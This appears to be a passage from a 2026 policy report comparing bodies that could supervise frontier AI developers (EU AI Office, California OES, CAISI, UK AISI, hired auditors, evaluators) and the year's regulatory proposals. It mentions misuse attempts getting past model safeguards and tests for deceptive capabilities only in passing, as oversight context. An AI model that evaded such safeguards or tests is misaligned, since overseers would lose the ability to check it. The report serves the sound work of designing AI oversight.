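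| Condition | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted documents from companies that signed the Code; on paper for the rest | Summaries and incident reports only | Models, if companies agree | Models, if companies agree |
| Expertise | Partial | The law does not require any | Strong but small | Strong |
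| Continuity | On paper, through regular reports | On paper, through quarterly summaries | Weak, with no permanent head | Partial, through repeated testing |
| Power to compel | On paper, since August 2, 2026 | Absent, though the attorney general can sue | Absent | Absent |
| Independence | From companies, but part of the European Commission | From companies, but part of the state government | Weak, with staff reporting informally to the White House | From companies, but part of the government |

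### Staff and money

Assigning one of Bennett's 20-person teams to each of six companies would take 120 people. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, and many of them promote AI research or work on rules for ordinary AI products. The UK institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has over three times the staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would mean CAISI has a few dozen people.

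CAISI has about $15 million this year, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times as much, which would be somewhat under $90 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives a ratio of eight to one but excludes the loan, so the two comparisons roughly agree.

If each supervisor cost $300,000 a year in pay and support, 120 of them would cost $36 million, more than twice CAISI's funding. A House bill would set the budget at $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

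Funding alone would not fill the posts, because AI companies pay specialists much more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This would bring in expertise but reduce continuity, and perhaps independence.

### The EU AI Office

Companies that sign the EU Code must give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and model reports. The office can therefore read test results, such as the 35% rate at which misuse attempts get past the safeguards in the example entry, even if a company leaves them out of its public summary. For companies that have not signed, such as Meta, the office can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. It could ask for an existing risk register, but the Act does not require a company to start one.

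The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

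By December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how readily it will use them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had strong powers but were slow to use them.

The Act does not provide for a dedicated team at each company, so the office's staff would know the companies mainly through the companies' own reports. The office can appoint outside experts to make up for a shortage of testers, but it still needs people who can judge the experts' findings. It is also less independent than a separate agency would be, because the commissioners who would answer for recalling an American model also conduct the EU's trade policy with the United States.

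### California's Office of Emergency Services

In California, AI developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. They send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Members of the public can report incidents too.

The office can pass these reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The law does not give it the power to demand the evidence behind a summary, question a developer's engineers or delay a release.

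California's attorney general can sue a developer that does not report or that breaks its own framework, but the office has too little information to discover most violations. The state's system works best for incidents that a company already knows about and has to disclose.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered some of the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But neither AI companies nor other parts of the government have any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

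The centre has also lost much of its independence this year. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

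By November CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior people there outright. Critics fear that political staff could now soften or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both effects are plausible. CAISI's findings have lacked influence, but a tester that must please the White House is less useful as a check on companies the White House favours.

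### Reviews under Executive Order 14409

The main federal arrangement for reviewing models before release gives CAISI no defined role. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. It does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult its parent institute.

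The order leaves two large gaps. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Its 30-day window also does not suit a model that a company never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, even if that model might be dangerous inside the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

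In practice, companies have found it hard to refuse. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, while officials were still designing the process, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". De Mooy notes that the government still lacks statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, an emergency law.

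The American government therefore has considerable power over developers, but its best testers do not control how that power is used. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and that the results had little effect. The decision resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

Officials finished a framework for the reviews in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*. Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would help criminals and let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the test classified. The United States did this for decades with encryption. Exporters knew what key length would bring a product under review, but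 not how officials would assess it. De Mooy also proposes that a review end in permission to release unless the government gives a legal reason for continuing, and that developers be allowed to appeal.

A developer that knows the government's threshold could put it in its risk register as a trigger. If the threshold is secret, the developer can only ask officials whether a particular model is covered.

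### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute shows that a government can learn a lot without legal powers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' reports listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The institute also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

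But the institute tests models only because companies let it, and the companies decide what to do about the results. If it found that 60% of misuse attempts got past a model's safeguards, it could tell the developer and warn ministers, but it could not delay the release. Companies have reasons to cooperate, including free help from skilled testers, but those reasons are weakest when the institute is likely to find something that would delay a valuable product.

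The institute's access also depends partly on the US government. Conner lists open questions about the secret US framework, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the institute would have no legal remedy.

### Auditors that companies hire

In the United States, private auditors may soon do some of a regulator's work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

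The commitment had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards are in place. The audits have no completion deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

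Such auditors could meet the expertise condition if the companies chose well, but the commitment guarantees little else. The company picks the auditor, presumably pays for the work, and decides how much to show the auditor. Reporting to a board committee is better than reporting to the head of product, but Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors also reported to a board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify what auditors must test.

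The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees advantages in this flexibility. Companies can avoid a slow government licensing system for auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still punish a company that broke its public promise. Cato mainly objects that the document defines the companies' duties but not the government's powers. A company cannot tell whether a bad audit would lead to a lawsuit, an export ban or nothing. That uncertainty could discourage it from giving its auditor full access.

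Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits. A legal duty is more durable than a pledge, which a company can drop when it expects a bad result. But a required audit can still be shallow, so the state needs officials who can tell whether it was thorough. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, notes that a few states, now including California, have adopted a system of "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check developers.

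### Third-party evaluators

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have more relevant experience than most auditors, since they already test frontier models and investigate incidents. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job. But Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, and Leicht says evaluators had six days to investigate a recent incident.

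Evaluators therefore have expertise but no power, and only as much access and continuity as a developer allows. Their independence is harder to judge. They can publish criticism, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, but Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and a developer may not invite back an evaluator that is too harsh.

The growth of private testing has also made the government's role less clear. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what part government testing plays if companies are to set up internal evaluations and hire outside ones. The government could check those evaluations, but it would need capable staff of its own to do so.

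### The proposals of 2026

Most of the year's proposals would assign developers an outside examiner, but they differ on who would employ the examiner and what would happen after a bad report.

| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Power over developers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under government supervision | None at first; later, a condition of releasing models in the US | Companies would fund their own examiner |
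| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed through CAISI | Companies must have an auditor but need not take its advice | It would override state laws |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Binding standards, penalties and emergency orders | The government lacks the staff, and the arrangement is intrusive |
| Leicht | Third-party evaluators inside companies | Pressure from the White House | It relies on the goodwill of the administration |
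| Dario Amodei | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government could block risky training | It could entrench the leading companies |

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his proposal on July 14. He modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

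Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could work but object to its probable funding (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe. They would also tie funding to access, including access to internal models, over several years so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would solve much of the continuity problem that evaluators now face.

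The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license the auditors. Most Democrats rejected its provision on overriding state AI laws as too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Their objection is substantial because the draft would not require a company to follow its auditor's recommendations. Replacing a state law that had penalties with an audit the company could ignore might leave the public less protected. The more modest bill that funds CAISI at $20 million has bipartisan support and would write the centre's role into law. That would make CAISI harder to sideline but would not let it compel companies to do anything.

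In November, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that combines evaluators inside companies with a government power to block dangerous training. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture". Established companies sometimes favour rules that burden smaller rivals, but an obligation limited to developers with very large training budgets would mostly burden Anthropic and its closest competitors.

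Australia is also planning a regulator, which could set conditions for selling models in the country. But the leading developers keep most of their engineers, records and internal models elsewhere, so the regulator would probably depend on cooperation with foreign regulators for access and continuity.

### Government examiners or private evaluators

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contains the proposal closest to bank supervision. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine each developer's practices, while other federal staff tested its models. ARI wants both because testing can show that a developer did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, and examiners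 can find out if the developer never ran the test.

Leicht would put third-party evaluators in the companies instead, reading internal messages and logs and talking to executives. He gives four reasons for not using government staff:

- The government does not have enough experts, while evaluators can hire quickly.
- Several departments are competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could be wasted if another won.
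- Evaluators already know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking freely if officials joined their conversations.
- Officials embedded in private companies would be too intrusive, and an organisation in between would keep some distance from political power.

CAISI's experience supports the second reason well. The third is both an advantage and a risk, because good relations with a company's staff are also how capture begins. Leicht accepts this and suggests rotating evaluators and supporting more organisations. He also concedes that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee them.

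Under ARI's plan, government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough qualified private verifiers appeared, each developer would face one government examiner and one verifier of its choice for each kind of risk. In a final phase, it would face two verifiers, one of its choice and one assigned by the government. The government would still do some examinations itself, repeating the verifiers' work to catch poor quality. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

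ARI's version meets all five conditions on paper, and Leicht's could begin much sooner. His requires only that the White House tell companies to admit evaluators, and the companies would probably comply to avoid a dispute. But such an informal arrangement could end as easily as it began, and the evaluators could do nothing if the administration ignored them. Leicht would prefer legislation and sees his plan as a stopgap. The two proposals are compatible if a law later turns the evaluators into supervised verifiers and gives the government its own examiners.

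Under ARI's plan, developers would also report how far AI was automating their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. Anthropic disclosed in a November filing for investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. A supervisor would have had more use for the figures behind that finding than investors did.

### Whether supervision should wait for better measurement

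One respectable argument for delay is that AI safety tests are still unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues describe frontier testing as lacking a settled science, with tests that saturate, results that often lack error margins, and certificates that can be out of date as soon as the model changes. A column in Semafor compares AI safety testing with aviation in the 1920s, when nobody yet knew how to make flying safe. A regulator that acted on such tests could block useful products for no good reason. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

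Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a regulator's test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. Of 100 models, the test would flag an average of 19 safe ones and 4.5 dangerous ones. If the regulator banned every flagged model, about four in five of the bans would be mistakes.

The same test would be useful if the regulator instead sent examiners to look more closely at each flagged model. The examiners would spend time on 19 harmless models but would reach nearly all the dangerous ones. Poor measurement is therefore a strong reason not to impose lasting bans based on one score, but it does little to weaken the case for closer examination.

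Supervisors could answer many of their questions without an agreed measure of risk. Nobody had to estimate the chance of an epidemic to find that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms, or that OpenAI's staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert. A supervisor could also notice that a developer had moved a trigger just before its model reached it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and stating openly that early findings are provisional. They treat the unanswered questions as a guide to designing the regulator and "not reasons to delay".

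Defenders of supervision argue that uncertainty favours it, because supervisors can change their questions more freely than writers of fixed rules can. Supervision would also help produce better measures, since much of the evidence is inside companies. ARI makes this point about automated research, where the data that could settle whether progress is about to accelerate sharply come from internal systems that developers have reasons to keep private. The NRC did not wait for better measures either, and sent resident inspectors to nuclear plants 22 years before it adopted its present system of coloured indicators.

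The weakness in this reply is that discretion without agreed measures can become arbitrary, as the American reviews did in the summer of 2026. Companies learned that the government could stop a model, but not what would lead it to do so. ARI would let officials stop a model on the basis of an uncertain test, but would limit how long they could act without stronger evidence. Its emergency orders would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court could uphold an order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.
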